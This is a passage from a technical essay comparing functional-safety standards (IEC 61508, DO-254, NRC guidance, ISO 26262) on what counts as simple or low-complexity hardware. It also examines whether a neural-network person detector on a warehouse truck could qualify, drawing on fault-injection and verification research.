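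IEC kept the table of assumed faults in the 2010 edition and included an annex on chips with redundant circuits on the same piece of silicon. In the 2025 draft of the third edition, IEC keeps the separate limits for Type A and Type B, adds requirements for diagnostic functions and moves the material on semiconductors to a new Part 2-1. Analog Devices' *Is It Really a Diagnostic* notes that the third edition allows a compliant item to use diagnostics on a chip to detect failures of that same chip. However, a single fault, for example in a shared power supply or clock, may disable both the function and the circuit that monitors it.

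### Route 2H

Route 2H, new in the 2010 edition, replaces the SFF with field data. The HFT that a designer needs depends on the SIL and on how often the equipment calls on the function. PR electronics, a maker of signal converters, lists the minimum values:

| SIL | Demand | Minimum HFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 0 |
| 2 | Low | 0 |
| 2 | High or continuous | 1 |
| 3 | Any | 1 |
| 4 | Any | 2 |

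The guard on the blade, at SIL 2 and in high demand, needs two switches on this route as well.

The 2010 text, quoted in exida's *Back to the Basics 19 Route 2H*, requires that the data come from equipment in a similar application and environment and be collected according to published standards. Records from a valve in a clean, sheltered plant do not support a claim for a subsea valve. The analyst must also estimate how uncertain each failure rate is, for example with a 90% confidence interval, and include that uncertainty in the calculation of dangerous failure.

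IEC 61508 does not specify how much field experience is enough. Lundteigen cites exida's suggestion of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate that many hours. The manufacturer often depends on customers to record failures, and their records may be incomplete. A change to the hardware or software can also invalidate the earlier data. Route 2H is therefore easier to use for a valve whose design stays the same for twenty years than for a smart sensor with yearly software updates.

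Lundteigen compares the routes for a Type B pressure transmitter with an SFF of 85%, used in a low-demand function that needs SIL 2. Only Route 1H requires a second transmitter. But the uncertainty in the failure rates raises the calculated probability of failure, so the designer may end up adding a second transmitter anyway, or testing the first more often.

### The case for SFF and against it

Neither route would be necessary if designers could trust their predictions, because the probability of dangerous failure would then be enough for random hardware failures. According to IEC's 1999 draft, the limits ensure that the architecture is robust enough for the complexity involved, even where a purely mathematical approach would permit a higher SIL. Analog Devices attributes the SFF and HFT requirements to poor confidence in reliability predictions. Lundteigen compares the limits to brake pads,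 since an optimistic failure rate leads to a design that is too simple.

This distrust is reasonable. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) describes the usual model, a constant random failure rate over an item's useful life, as a useful approximation. Industrial databases tend to give conservative rates because they often include more than random hardware failures. But the association warns that the reliability of similar components can vary with their source.

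An advantage of SFF here is that it is a ratio, so it does not change if all the failure rates are wrong by the same factor. If every failure rate of the 85% sensor is actually three times the predicted value, the probability of dangerous failure triples to about 2 × 10⁻³ and moves from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 2 range, but the SFF is still 85%. An error in how the analyst divides the rates into safe and dangerous does affect the SFF.

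The SFF causes trouble mostly because it does not measure how often an element fails dangerously. Analog Devices' *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF* collects inconsistencies in the measure, and its first example starts from a well-designed item with expensive, highly reliable components. To construct a similar case, suppose a better sensor has only 20 safe, 30 dangerous detected and 50 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours. It has a third as many dangerous undetected failures as the original sensor over the same period, but its SFF is 50%. As a Type B element without redundancy, the better sensor is not allowed at any SIL, while the original supports SIL 1.

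A designer can also raise an element's SFF by adding safe failures, which makes the element worse. If the original sensor's safe failures rise from 400 to 900 per billion hours, its SFF becomes 1,350 / 1,500, or 90%, and its Type B limit rises from SIL 1 to SIL 2. Dangerous failures are as frequent as before, but safe failures now cause more than twice as many unnecessary shutdowns. Operators tired of false alarms may be tempted to bypass the sensor.

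Before 2010, a manufacturer could raise the SFF without causing extra shutdowns, because the formula also counted failures with no effect on the safety function. exida says that companies were "cheating" by adding parts that could fail without consequence. Parts with 500 such failures per billion hours would have raised the sensor's SFF to the same 90%. IEC removed no-effect failures from the formula in the second edition, but safe failures still count.

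PTQ (2024), a magazine for the refining industry, describes a Type A shutdown valve in a SIL 3 function. The designer needs three valves in series if the SFF is below 60%, and two valves if it is 60% or more. According to PTQ, designers and manufacturers have therefore always tried to show an SFF of at least 60%, to save the cost of a valve.

The result also depends on assumptions about the application. Analog Devices' *Can an Element Have More Than One SFF* identifies the demand rate and the safety accuracy as inputs to the analysis. Safety accuracy is roughly the measurement error that the safety function can tolerate. A fault that shifts a pressure reading by 3% is dangerous if the function can tolerate only 2%, but harmless if it can tolerate 5%. The figure on a sensor's certificate may therefore not hold when the same sensor is used in another application.

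On balance, the case for limiting calculated claims is much stronger than the case for using SFF to set the limit. A minimum HFT protects even when the predicted failure rates are wrong, as long as the redundant parts do not fail from a common cause. SFF gives credit for detected failures, which is sensible, but it gives the same credit for extra safe failures. Route 2H avoids this problem, but few manufacturers of new electronics will have the data it requires.

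### Sound hardware with the wrong program

Both routes concern hardware safety integrity. Following IEC 61508, *Architectural Constraints*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, defines this as the part of safety integrity that relates to dangerous random hardware failures. Software and systematic safety integrity are separate requirements, and the lowest of the three limits the product's overall SIL. A product with SIL 2 hardware and SIL 1 software is therefore limited to SIL 1.

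A high SFF or HFT is not evidence that an element performs the right function. Lundteigen gives the example of measuring the level in a tank, where several measuring principles are available but perhaps only one or two reliably give the true level. If the designer chooses the wrong principle, three sensors with an SFF of 99% can all give wrong readings.

The same applies to the camera that missed a hand in a grey glove. Its designer could add a second processor and a comparator that stops the motor whenever the two outputs differ, which would catch most random faults in either processor. But if both processors run the same program with the same fitted parameters, both will miss the hand, and the comparator will not stop the motor because their outputs agree.

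## How do aviation, nuclear and automotive standards separate simple from complex?

An engineer can decide whether hardware is low-complexity or Type A without considering a case like the camera's, where two fault-free processors agree on a wrong answer. Aviation and nuclear regulators start by asking whether engineers can show that a device behaves correctly in every condition. Carmakers classify hardware parts by how much an engineer can establish about them without knowing how they were designed.

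### Aviation: tests and analyses for every foreseeable condition

The aviation rule comes from DO-254, guidance on airborne electronic hardware that the US standards body RTCA published in April 2000. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the equivalent document as ED-80. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) explains how to apply the rule to custom devices, which are chips whose logic the equipment maker designs. Such a device is simple only if "a comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses" can ensure that it performs correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. The European regulator EASA has the same rule in *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*.

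A deterministic test gives the same result every time it is run from the same starting point, so a case that passes once does not need retesting. Analyses matter at least as much, because engineers can use them to avoid testing every case. If the design shows that two parts of a chip cannot affect each other, engineers can verify each part alone. The word "foreseeable" limits the conditions to those that somebody could expect, so the result depends partly on how well the engineers anticipate them.

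The FAA lists what to examine but sets no numerical limits. Engineers look at the number and simplicity of the device's functions and interfaces, how it processes data, and whether its functions are independent. For digital logic, they also count the independent clocks and the state machines, which are circuits that step between a fixed set of states. Two state machines with ten states each have 20 states to verify if neither affects the other, but 100 combinations if they interact. With three such machines, the figures are 30 and 1,000. The FAA therefore warns that an item built entirely from simple items may be complex.

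As in IEC 61508, anything that does not qualify as simple is complex. The applicant records the classification in a certification plan and has to justify it only if the device is classed as simple.

For a simple device, the applicant must define the functions, verify them completely through tests and analyses, keep the design and its problem reports under control so that others can reproduce the device, and check that the finished device matches the design. For a complex device, the applicant must follow DO-254 in full and meet the FAA's additional objectives. These include validating every requirement, which means checking that the requirements are correct and complete. At the two most demanding development assurance levels, A and B, someone independent must do this validation. The applicant must also trace the detailed design back to the requirements at those levels and specify how the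 device should behave in abnormal and boundary conditions.

They may also measure code coverage, which shows which parts of the design description the simulations have exercised. The FAA cautions that coverage does not show whether the tests of the requirements are complete. A simulation can run every line of a design without detecting that the designer forgot to include a function.

The FAA thus gives the maker of a simple device a short list of duties, which the IEC has never done for users of its low-complexity exemption. Classifying a device as simple mostly reduces documentation, since the applicant still has to verify every function. But engineers could apply the FAA's criteria and still disagree about whether a mid-sized chip is simple.

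### Nuclear power: testing every combination

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no general class of simple equipment. The closest it comes is *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (revision 9, 2024), which its staff use to review digital controls for reactors. The document addresses common cause failure from a hidden design defect, which one plant condition could trigger in every redundant channel at once.

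An applicant may drop such a failure from further consideration if testing shows that engineers have found and corrected every latent design defect. NRC accepts this route only where "the design is simple enough to allow such testing". In a table on the website of NRC, the criterion appears as "testability" that covers all external and internal states. Under the current revision, the tests must include:

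- every possible combination of inputs, and every possible sequence of inputs;
- for analogue inputs, every combination over the whole operating range, and defined conditions above and below it;
- every path that the logic can execute;
- every transition between functional states, among all modes of operation; and
- a check of all outputs, in every case, against results set in advance.

Unused inputs do not count if the system can force them to a defined safe state. The tested system must accurately represent the one the plant will install, and the results must account for spurious operation, in which equipment acts when no action is needed.

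The amount of testing is easy to work out for a small digital device. With n on/off inputs and k bits of memory, the number of cases is

2ⁿ × 2ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁺ᵏ

where each case is one combination of inputs applied in one internal state. Every extra input or bit of memory doubles the work. At a thousand tests per second, the times are as follows:

| Device | Cases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, no memory | 4 | Less than a second |
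| 20 inputs, no memory | About 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 20 inputs, 10 bits of memory | About 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 3 analogue inputs with 4,096 levels each, no memory | About 69 billion | 2.2 years |
| 32 inputs, 32 bits of memory | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 million years |

The analogue row counts only the levels that the device can distinguish after converting each voltage to a number. The voltage itself can take infinitely many values, so nobody can test every combination.

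These figures also assume that the tester can put the device directly into any internal state. A tester who can reach the states only through the inputs has to test sequences of inputs. Four inputs have 16 combinations, so there are 16ᴸ sequences of L steps. For ten steps there are about 1.1 trillion sequences, which would take about 35 years to test at a thousand per second, and the tests would still miss a defect that appears only at the eleventh step. NRC gives no maximum sequence length. An engineer who knows all the internal states can avoid this difficulty, but identifying them requires an analysis of the design.

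As a system grows, the number of correct states increases much faster than the number of single faults considered in an IEC-style analysis. The kilobyte of memory with 16,384 single stuck-cell faults can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different contents when it has no faults, a number with 2,467 digits.

Suppose a chip without memory stops a production line when any of 40 guard switches opens. Testing all 2⁴⁰ input combinations would again take about 35 years. An engineer who reads the design can see that each switch acts independently and in the same way, so 41 tests might be enough, one with every switch closed and one for each switch opened alone. This chip could well be simple under the DO-254 rule, which allows analysis, but it fails NRC's testing criteria if they are read literally.

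The NRC acknowledges that few systems can pass. It says that, apart from some relatively simple designs, digital systems have too many failure mechanisms for anyone to know them all or test the systems fully. Lists of failure modes would be a poor substitute at present. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, say that engineers still do not classify these systems' failure modes consistently and have only limited operating experience with them.

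### What a nuclear applicant can do instead

An applicant whose system is too complex to test fully can still get approval. One way is to build diversity into the system, for example by using different algorithms or technologies. Each diverse portion must be able to perform the safety function alone, and the portions must not share any resource, such as memory or a power supply, whose failure could defeat the function. The applicant can also use separate equipment to limit the consequences of a failure, or show that the consequences are acceptable or that the failure is not significant for risk.

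NRC also considers other techniques case by case, such as a watchdog timer that works independently of the software and puts the actuators in the safe state. NRC may accept that such a timer deals with certain common cause failures, but the timer does not make a system low-complexity under IEC 61508.

In a draft of the ninth revision, NRC asked for independent confirmation that the hazard analysis behind such an alternative technique was "correct and complete". The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, objected that this went beyond reasonable assurance and was stricter than what NRC accepts for the accidents a plant is designed to withstand. In NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff answered that nobody can ensure a design is completely free of common cause failure. An applicant who reduces diversity therefore has to justify more confidence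 in the design. The final text drops the request for independent confirmation and asks for an analysis that is "sufficiently correct and complete".

NRC's answer is persuasive for a reactor trip system, where one missed defect could disable every channel. For equipment of lower safety significance, NRC accepts a less rigorous qualitative assessment based on the design's features, the quality of the development process and operating experience, supported by a failure analysis. The method comes from a supplement to its Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22. In November 2026 NRC proposed revisions to both documents. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the draft removes wording that seemed to stop plant operators from making digital changes to reactor protection systems without prior NRC approval, and clarifies that the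 qualitative method is meant for software common cause failure. If NRC adopts the draft, more operators may try to use the method for important systems, although under the current Branch Technical Position it is sufficient only for less important ones.

### Road vehicles: three classes of hardware element

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Part 8, on supporting processes, has three classes for hardware elements that their makers did not develop under the standard. Electronic Design's *Understand ISO 26262 Hardware-Element Classes to Ensure Safe Designs* (2022), an article promoting Texas Instruments products, describes them roughly as follows:

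| Class | What an engineer can analyse | Examples | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Few or no states, with no need to know how the maker developed the part | Capacitor, transistor, simple logic gate | Evaluate it as part of the larger system |
| II | Few states, with no need for implementation details | Operational amplifier, data converter | Evaluate it under a plan, with analysis and tests |
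| III | Many operating modes, impossible to analyse without knowing the development process and implementation | Microprocessor, motor drive, single-board computer | Also show that the risk from systematic faults is sufficiently low |

The class also depends on whether the part contains safety mechanisms, which detect or control its failures. Class I elements have none, class II elements may have none, and class III elements have them. Such mechanisms make a part safer, but they are also extra functions that an engineer has to understand.

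A functional-safety engineer at Analog Devices doubts that ISO 26262 has any equivalent of low complexity or Type A. The doubt is justified for Type A. ISO 26262 uses different hardware metrics from IEC 61508, and Electronic Design reports that their limits depend on the automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, without mentioning the element's class. ISO 26262 also has no system-level counterpart to low complexity, because its classes apply to single elements.

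The claim goes too far for individual parts. A class I element is close to a component with well-defined failure modes in IEC 61508, and a microprocessor is in the most demanding class, just as it is Type B under IEC 61508. In both standards, a part that engineers can fully understand needs less evidence. The boundaries still differ, because an operational amplifier may have well-known failure modes, and so be suitable for a low-complexity system, yet it is in class II and needs its own evaluation plan. Part 8 therefore offers automotive engineers something similar to low complexity, but they could not carry a classification over from IEC 61508.

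The classes do not cover how well a vehicle system performs when it has no faults. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* excludes this nominal performance from its scope, even for functions that have their own performance standards, such as adaptive cruise control.

### What each scheme covers

| Scheme | Failure modes | Behaviour under fault | Correct behaviour in all conditions |
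|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, low-complexity system | Well defined for every component | Completely determined | Not part of the definition |
| DO-254, simple device | Not part of the rule | Not part of the rule | Shown by tests and analyses, for all foreseeable conditions |
| NRC, testing criterion | Not part of the criterion | Separate guidance covers single random failures | Shown by testing, for all input combinations and sequences |
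| ISO 26262-8, class I element | No explicit list required | Evaluated within the larger system | Not required, but its few states must be open to analysis |

Under IEC 61508, engineers decide whether a system is low-complexity by working out how it behaves when something breaks. The aviation and nuclear tests also cover its behaviour when nothing is broken, although both define correct behaviour as meeting requirements already written.

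The results can differ even for a very small device. A programmable chip with eight inputs and no memory in its logic has 256 input combinations. Engineers can test them all in under a second, so the chip could be simple under DO-254 and pass NRC's criterion. But it may still contain a great many transistors whose failure modes nobody can list, in which case a machine that depends on it would not be low-complexity under IEC 61508.

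## Does a machine-learning component pass the low-complexity test?

A driverless truck carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A camera on its front takes greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 possible levels per pixel. A neural network turns each image into a score, and if the score is above a set threshold, a relay cuts the drive power and applies the brake. The hazardous event is the truck hitting a person, and the safety function is stopping the truck when a person is in its path.

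A neural network is a long calculation in stages. At each stage, many small units multiply the numbers they receive by weights, add the products and pass a simple function of the sum to the next stage. The truck's network has 25 million parameters, a common size for image recognition, and nearly all of them are weights. Each parameter is a 32-bit number that the developers froze before delivery.

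Like the camera at the blade, a machine-learning component consists of a processor, inference code and fitted parameters. Any one of these layers could disqualify the whole stopping system, but a designer should still test all three, because buying a better processor will not help if the parameters fail the test for a separate reason.

### The processor

The processor is a Type B element whose failure modes nobody can list in full, so it fails the first condition even without a neural network. It would also fail the condition if it ran a conventional program that steered the truck along a painted line.

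Networks of this size often run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs the same arithmetic on many numbers in parallel. For *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated hardware faults in a detailed circuit model of a data-centre GPU, reduced to two of its processing blocks. In each run, they held one point in the logic permanently at 0 or 1 while the model ran one of 63 small test programs. They repeated this for many points, which took more than three million simulator hours. About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption, where the fault produces a wrong result without any warning, and about 28,000 ended in a hang or an error that the hardware flagged.

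Just over half of the corrupted values were zeros, 48% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers, and only 1% were infinities or "not a number" codes, the values software often checks for. Fewer than 40% of the ordinary-looking wrong numbers differed from the correct value in a single bit. A fault in the control logic often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a block's output.

An analyst who lists only single flipped bits would therefore miss most of these effects. The proportions come from permanent faults in one chip design, and the truck may well use a different chip, but they still show that such a list is incomplete. Better memory protection would not have helped much, because the modelled GPU already had error-correcting codes on its memory and caches, and the corruption came from faults in the logic.

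Silent corruption also occurs in service. Tung and colleagues cite reports that it caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions while Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, and that Google encountered it every week or two while training Gemini. It would occur far less often in one truck with one processor, but these reports can include only the cases that somebody eventually noticed.

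### The inference code

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) assumes that developers write the inference code under a normal functional safety process. That is realistic because the specification is exact. For given weights and a given image, every stage has one correct result, apart from rounding. A second team can write the same calculation independently and compare the two programs' results number by number. The code for a plain network also performs the same operations in the same order for every image, whereas a conventional control program may take thousands of different paths.

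The code still has no well-defined list of failure modes, because a programmer can make any mistake that the language allows, such as reading the image's rows as columns or letting a sum overflow when the image is very bright. If developers prove that the code matches its specification, they do not need such a list, because no coding faults remain. Such a proof is feasible for a few hundred lines of simple code, but much harder for the large libraries and compilers that most developers use to run networks on GPUs.

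This layer therefore does about as well as other software of the same size. If anything, it is easier to check than the code that plans the truck's route.

### What counts as a component of a network?

The fitted parameters are harder to classify. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) states that medical regulators generally treat a model and its implementation as software, although other software, the training procedure, generated large parts of it. But a reviewer cannot read 25 million weights the way one reads a program. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), data determine most of what a machine-learning component does, whereas a conventional program mostly follows written instructions.

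To apply the condition on failure modes, an analyst must decide what counts as a component of the network. If the whole network is one component, it has two failure modes: the score is too low when a person is in the path, or too high when nobody is there. As with the two-entry list for a microcontroller, nobody could use this list to work out which people the truck would hit, or in what light.

An analyst who examines single units has no standard for saying that one has failed, because no designer assigned it a function. Some units in image networks respond mainly to something recognisable, such as a vertical edge, but they were not designed to do so, and many others respond to mixtures that nobody can name.

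The same problem is clearest in a single weight, because nobody wrote a requirement for its value. If a weight changes from 0.0200 to 0.0210, an engineer cannot tell from the two numbers whether anything is wrong. The original value was not strictly the right one either, since a second training run on the same images, from a different random start, would produce 25 million different weights that might detect people equally well. By contrast, the designer of the blade guard can specify exactly that a contactor must open when its coil loses current.

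The memory cell that holds one bit of the weight does have a function, which is to return the value the software last wrote. It has well-defined failure modes: it can stick at 0, stick at 1 or flip. But these hardware failure modes do not explain why a network with no fault at all can miss a person in dark clothing. Morikawa and Matsubara note that the root cause of a wrong output is very hard to find in such a network, and that developers cannot predict in detail what retraining will change. Developers have to validate the whole system again after any retraining.

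### Eight hundred million faults

The stored-bit faults can at least be counted. With 25 million 32-bit weights, there are 800 million possible single-bit flips. A computer can go through all of them, and it can calculate exactly what the network will do with a given flip and a given image. The second condition, on behaviour under fault, might therefore seem possible to meet.

The effect of a flipped bit in a weight depends on the image as well as on the bit. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and 23 fraction bits. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of a weight of 0.02 changes it by about one part in ten million, which will hardly ever matter. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 6.8 × 10³⁶. Even this weight has no effect if the unit that feeds it outputs zero, because the product is still zero. If the same unit outputs 0.5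 for another image, the product is far larger than everything else in the sum.

The number of images is what makes a complete test impossible. Each of the 307,200 pixels can take 256 values, so the camera can in principle deliver

256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁷³⁹⁸¹¹

different images. At a thousand images per second, the testing times are as follows:

| Test | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every single-bit fault, on one image | 800 million | 9 days |
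| Every single-bit fault, on 10,000 images | 8 trillion | About 250 years |
| Every pair of faults, on one image | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | About 10 million years |
| Every single-bit fault, on every image | About 10⁷³⁹⁸²⁰ | Beyond any computer |

Nearly all of these images are meaningless noise that no warehouse would produce, but nobody can list the realistic ones either. Ten thousand recorded images are only a sample of them, and the definition requires behaviour to be completely determined.

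Experiments with much smaller networks run into the same limit. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) tested all 9.4 million single-bit faults in the intermediate results of ResNet8, a tiny network for small colour pictures, using 5,000 images. It describes an exhaustive test as infeasible for networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of larger photographs. The largest of these in the study has 232 million possible faults of this kind. The study also confirmed that the position of a bit is not enough to predict the effect of flipping it. In one stage of ResNet8, flipping the same bit left the accuracy almost unchanged for some original values and sharply reduced it for others.

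The method groups values for which a flip has a similar numerical effect and samples from each group. Injecting 34,934 faults instead of 9.4 million was enough to estimate, to within one percentage point at 99% confidence, how often a flip changes the network's answer. This is a good estimate of the rate, but it does not show what any particular untested fault would do.

The truck's software can avoid this difficulty for the stored weights by calculating a checksum, a short number that depends on every stored bit, and comparing it with the value recorded at delivery. If the two differ, the truck stops. Every single-bit fault in the stored weights then produces the same response, whatever is in front of the camera, so engineers can determine that response completely. A processor that reads a gigabyte per second can check the 100 megabytes of weights ten times a second, and a truck moving at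 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres between checks.

The checksum does not make the system low-complexity. It runs on the same processor, whose logic can corrupt a result after the weights have passed the check. It also does not test whether the weights were good when delivered.

### What fault-injection experiments found

An engineer who can't determine the effect of every fault will at least want to know how often a random one matters. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) tested three networks similar to the one in the truck. The networks, YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, draw boxes around people, cars and other objects in camera images. The researchers injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into the weights and, separately, into the intermediate results, and compared the boxes with those of the undamaged network.

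Bit flips in the intermediate results silently changed the detections in 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and flips in the weights did so in 1.5% to 4.2%. The remaining harmful flips produced infinities or "not a number" values, which a program can easily detect. These occurred in about 0.9% of cases for intermediate results in YOLOv3, and in 0.1% or less for all the weight flips. More than nine in ten harmful weight flips were therefore silent.

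Most random flips did nothing, but the effects of the others were often severe. The averages for a silently corrupted image were:

| Network | Location of the flip | Correct detections lost | False objects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Intermediate results | 41–47% | 36–333 |
| YOLOv3 | Weights | 21–23% | 59–198 |
| RetinaNet | Intermediate results | 16% | 33 |
| RetinaNet | Weights | 4% | 7 |
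| Faster R-CNN | Intermediate results | 25–33% | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Weights | 10–30% | 0 |

For the truck, a false detection causes an unnecessary stop, which is a safe failure, while missing a person is a dangerous one. Under faults, YOLOv3 would tend to detect many objects that aren't there, so the truck would often stop even when the network had missed a real person. Faster R-CNN loses objects without adding false ones. Its usual accuracy score changed by less than one percentage point under injected faults, so the score barely reflects this problem. A designer who chose a network by that score could pick the one whose random faults are most dangerous for this function.

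Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults at a lower level, into the instructions that a GPU executes. They used six language models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters and made 4,000 runs with each. One flipped bit led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flipped bits did so in 85.6%. If eight faults acted independently, one would expect

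1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 86%

so on average the faults neither reinforced nor cancelled each other much. The researchers counted any change in the generated text as an error, even one that made no difference to the meaning, which partly explains the high figures.

The measured rate of critical errors also depends on the level at which faults are injected. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening Strategies* (2024) shows this for three small image networks. At most 10% of faults caused a critical silent error when they corrupted the network's own numbers, for instance by holding one bit of a weight at 0 or 1. The share rose to as much as 31% when faults were injected into the processor's instructions. A safety calculation that uses the lower figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

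Random sampling also rarely finds uncommon faults with severe effects. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the driving network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, for which they cite over 53 billion possible double-bit faults. In simulated drives, random double faults brought the car too close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of runs and never caused a collision. Lane departures were as frequent as with no fault. The researchers then searched for the bits with the greatest effect on the planned path. Faults in those bits, at random moments, led to unsafe following distances in 31% of runs and lane departures in 68%. The gap is very large, although the comparison is not quite even because the random trials flipped only sign bits.

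The same thing could happen with the truck. Suppose an engineer injects 10,000 random faults and none of them is dangerous. By the usual statistical estimate, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of all the faults are dangerous, so up to 240,000 of the 800 million could still be dangerous. This result helps estimate a dangerous failure rate, because a random fault in service is unlikely to be one of them, but it is far from completely determining the behaviour under fault.

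### Small models and what a proof can cover

Nothing so far depends on the fact that the parameters came from training. A much smaller trained model can give very different results. Suppose the truck's maker replaces the camera with a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object, and fits a linear model to records of past stops:

s = 1.5v − d + 0.8

Here v is the truck's speed, from 0 to 2 metres per second, and d is the distance, from 0 to 10 metres. The truck brakes when s is above zero.

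One property the maker might want is that the truck always brakes for an object within half a metre. The score rises with speed and falls with distance, so its lowest value in that range is at v = 0 and d = 0.5, where s = 0.3. This is above zero, so a single calculation shows that the property holds for every speed and every distance up to half a metre.

The engineer can repeat the calculation for every fault in the stored numbers. The model has three 32-bit parameters, so there are 96 possible single-bit flips. If the sign of 1.5 flips, the score at full speed and half a metre drops to −2.7 and the truck does not brake. If the sign in front of d flips, the score is always positive and the truck never moves, which is safe. Checking the other 94 flips takes a few minutes, and a short program can check all 4,560 pairs of flips. For this property, the engineer can completely determine how the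 model behaves with faults in its parameters.

A small decision tree is just as easy to check. It applies a series of tests, such as whether the distance is below 2 metres, and each possible series of results leads to a fixed output. A tree with 50 endpoints divides all possible inputs into 50 regions, and the engineer only has to check the output for each. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) likewise exempts linear and shallow models with few sensor inputs from the difficulties of verifying deep networks. However, these simpler models perform less well. Delseny and colleagues say linear models have mathematical properties that make proof easier, but warn that they do poorly on complex problems or those with many inputs, and an image has 307,200 inputs.

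Small neural networks are in between. The best-known examples are 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 units in six layers. Each unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. For any given set of units that output zero, the whole network is a linear formula, and there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, such sets. A verification tool doesn't have to check each set separately, because it can calculate upper and lower limits for each unit and use them to rule out large groups of sets at once.

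In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a tool of this kind, Reluplex, to prove properties of these networks over whole ranges of inputs. One such property is that a network does not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the proofs took hours. The best tools in VNN-COMP, an annual competition, now settle nearly all of its ACAS Xu problems within minutes. They can also handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but usually for a much narrower property, for example that the answer stays the same when the pixels of one given image change slightly, and such a proof does not cover other images. Mohseni and colleagues point out that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can keep computing time from growing very rapidly with the size of the problem in the worst cases.

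Such a proof does not satisfy the condition on failure modes, because it covers the calculation and not the chip that performs it. A single proof also does not satisfy the condition on behaviour under fault, because it shows only that the intact network has the stated property. This is closer to what the FAA requires of a simple device than to anything in the IEC definition. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while a real processor rounds its results, and Delseny and colleagues list floating-point effects among the open concerns.

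Repeating the proof for every faulty version of the network would take much more computing, but it is possible. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, so if each has 32 bits, there are 425,760 possible single-bit flips. At one minute per proof, checking one property would take one computer 296 days, or a thousand computers about seven hours. Engineers could therefore determine whether that property still holds after each of these faults. However, the definition requires more than selected properties. For the blade guard, "the motor stops when the cover is up" covers the entire safety function, but a handful of properties for ACAS Xu leaves many encounters between aircraft in which the proofs do not show which advice would be dangerous.

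Nobody can prove even one useful property of the truck's network. The property would be that the truck stops for every image with a person in its path, but nobody can define those images in terms of pixels.

### What decides the answer

A trained model can be part of a low-complexity system. Suppose the warehouse has three on/off signals for each aisle: a light barrier at the entrance, a switch on the gate, and a switch on the truck that shows whether it carries a load. A training program produces a small decision tree from a year of near misses. Under the tree's rules, the truck must stop if something interrupts the light barrier. It must also stop if the gate is open and the truck is loaded, because a loaded truck needs more distance to brake.

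An electrician can build this tree without a processor. The light-barrier contact is wired in series with two parallel contacts, one that closes with the gate and one that closes when the truck is empty, and together they feed the contactor for the drive motor. Assume that the light barrier is a simple device with a relay output and well-known failure modes. Each of the four parts is then either working or in one of two failure modes, which gives 81 states, as many as for the guard with two switches and two contactors. Each state has eight combinations of signals to check, so an engineer can work through all 648 cases. The circuit meets both conditions of the definition even though its logic came from a machine-learning method. Engineers still have to check in the hazard analysis whether the tree has the right rules.

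If the same tree runs on a microcontroller, its logic is identical, but the system is no longer low-complexity because nobody can list the chip's failure modes. The truck's system would still fail the test if a hand-written vision program of similar size replaced its neural network, because engineers would still be unable to trace every fault through every image.

The label "AI" is therefore a poor guide to whether a component passes or fails the test. The classification depends on whether engineers can list how each physical part fails, trace each failure to the output for all inputs, and tell whether that output is dangerous. For most small trained models, the only obstacle is the processor, which is also an obstacle for any programmable controller. The warehouse camera would fail the test even if every failure mode of its hardware were known, because its designer could not work out how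 each fault affects the output for each image, or specify the correct output for every image to compare it with.

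## Why do the rules for complex systems not settle the matter?

The warehouse truck is not low-complexity, so its maker has to follow IEC 61508 in full. This causes no special difficulty for most programmable equipment, but the truck's maker gets stuck early, when the standard requires a specification of what the detector must do.

### From the hazard down to the code

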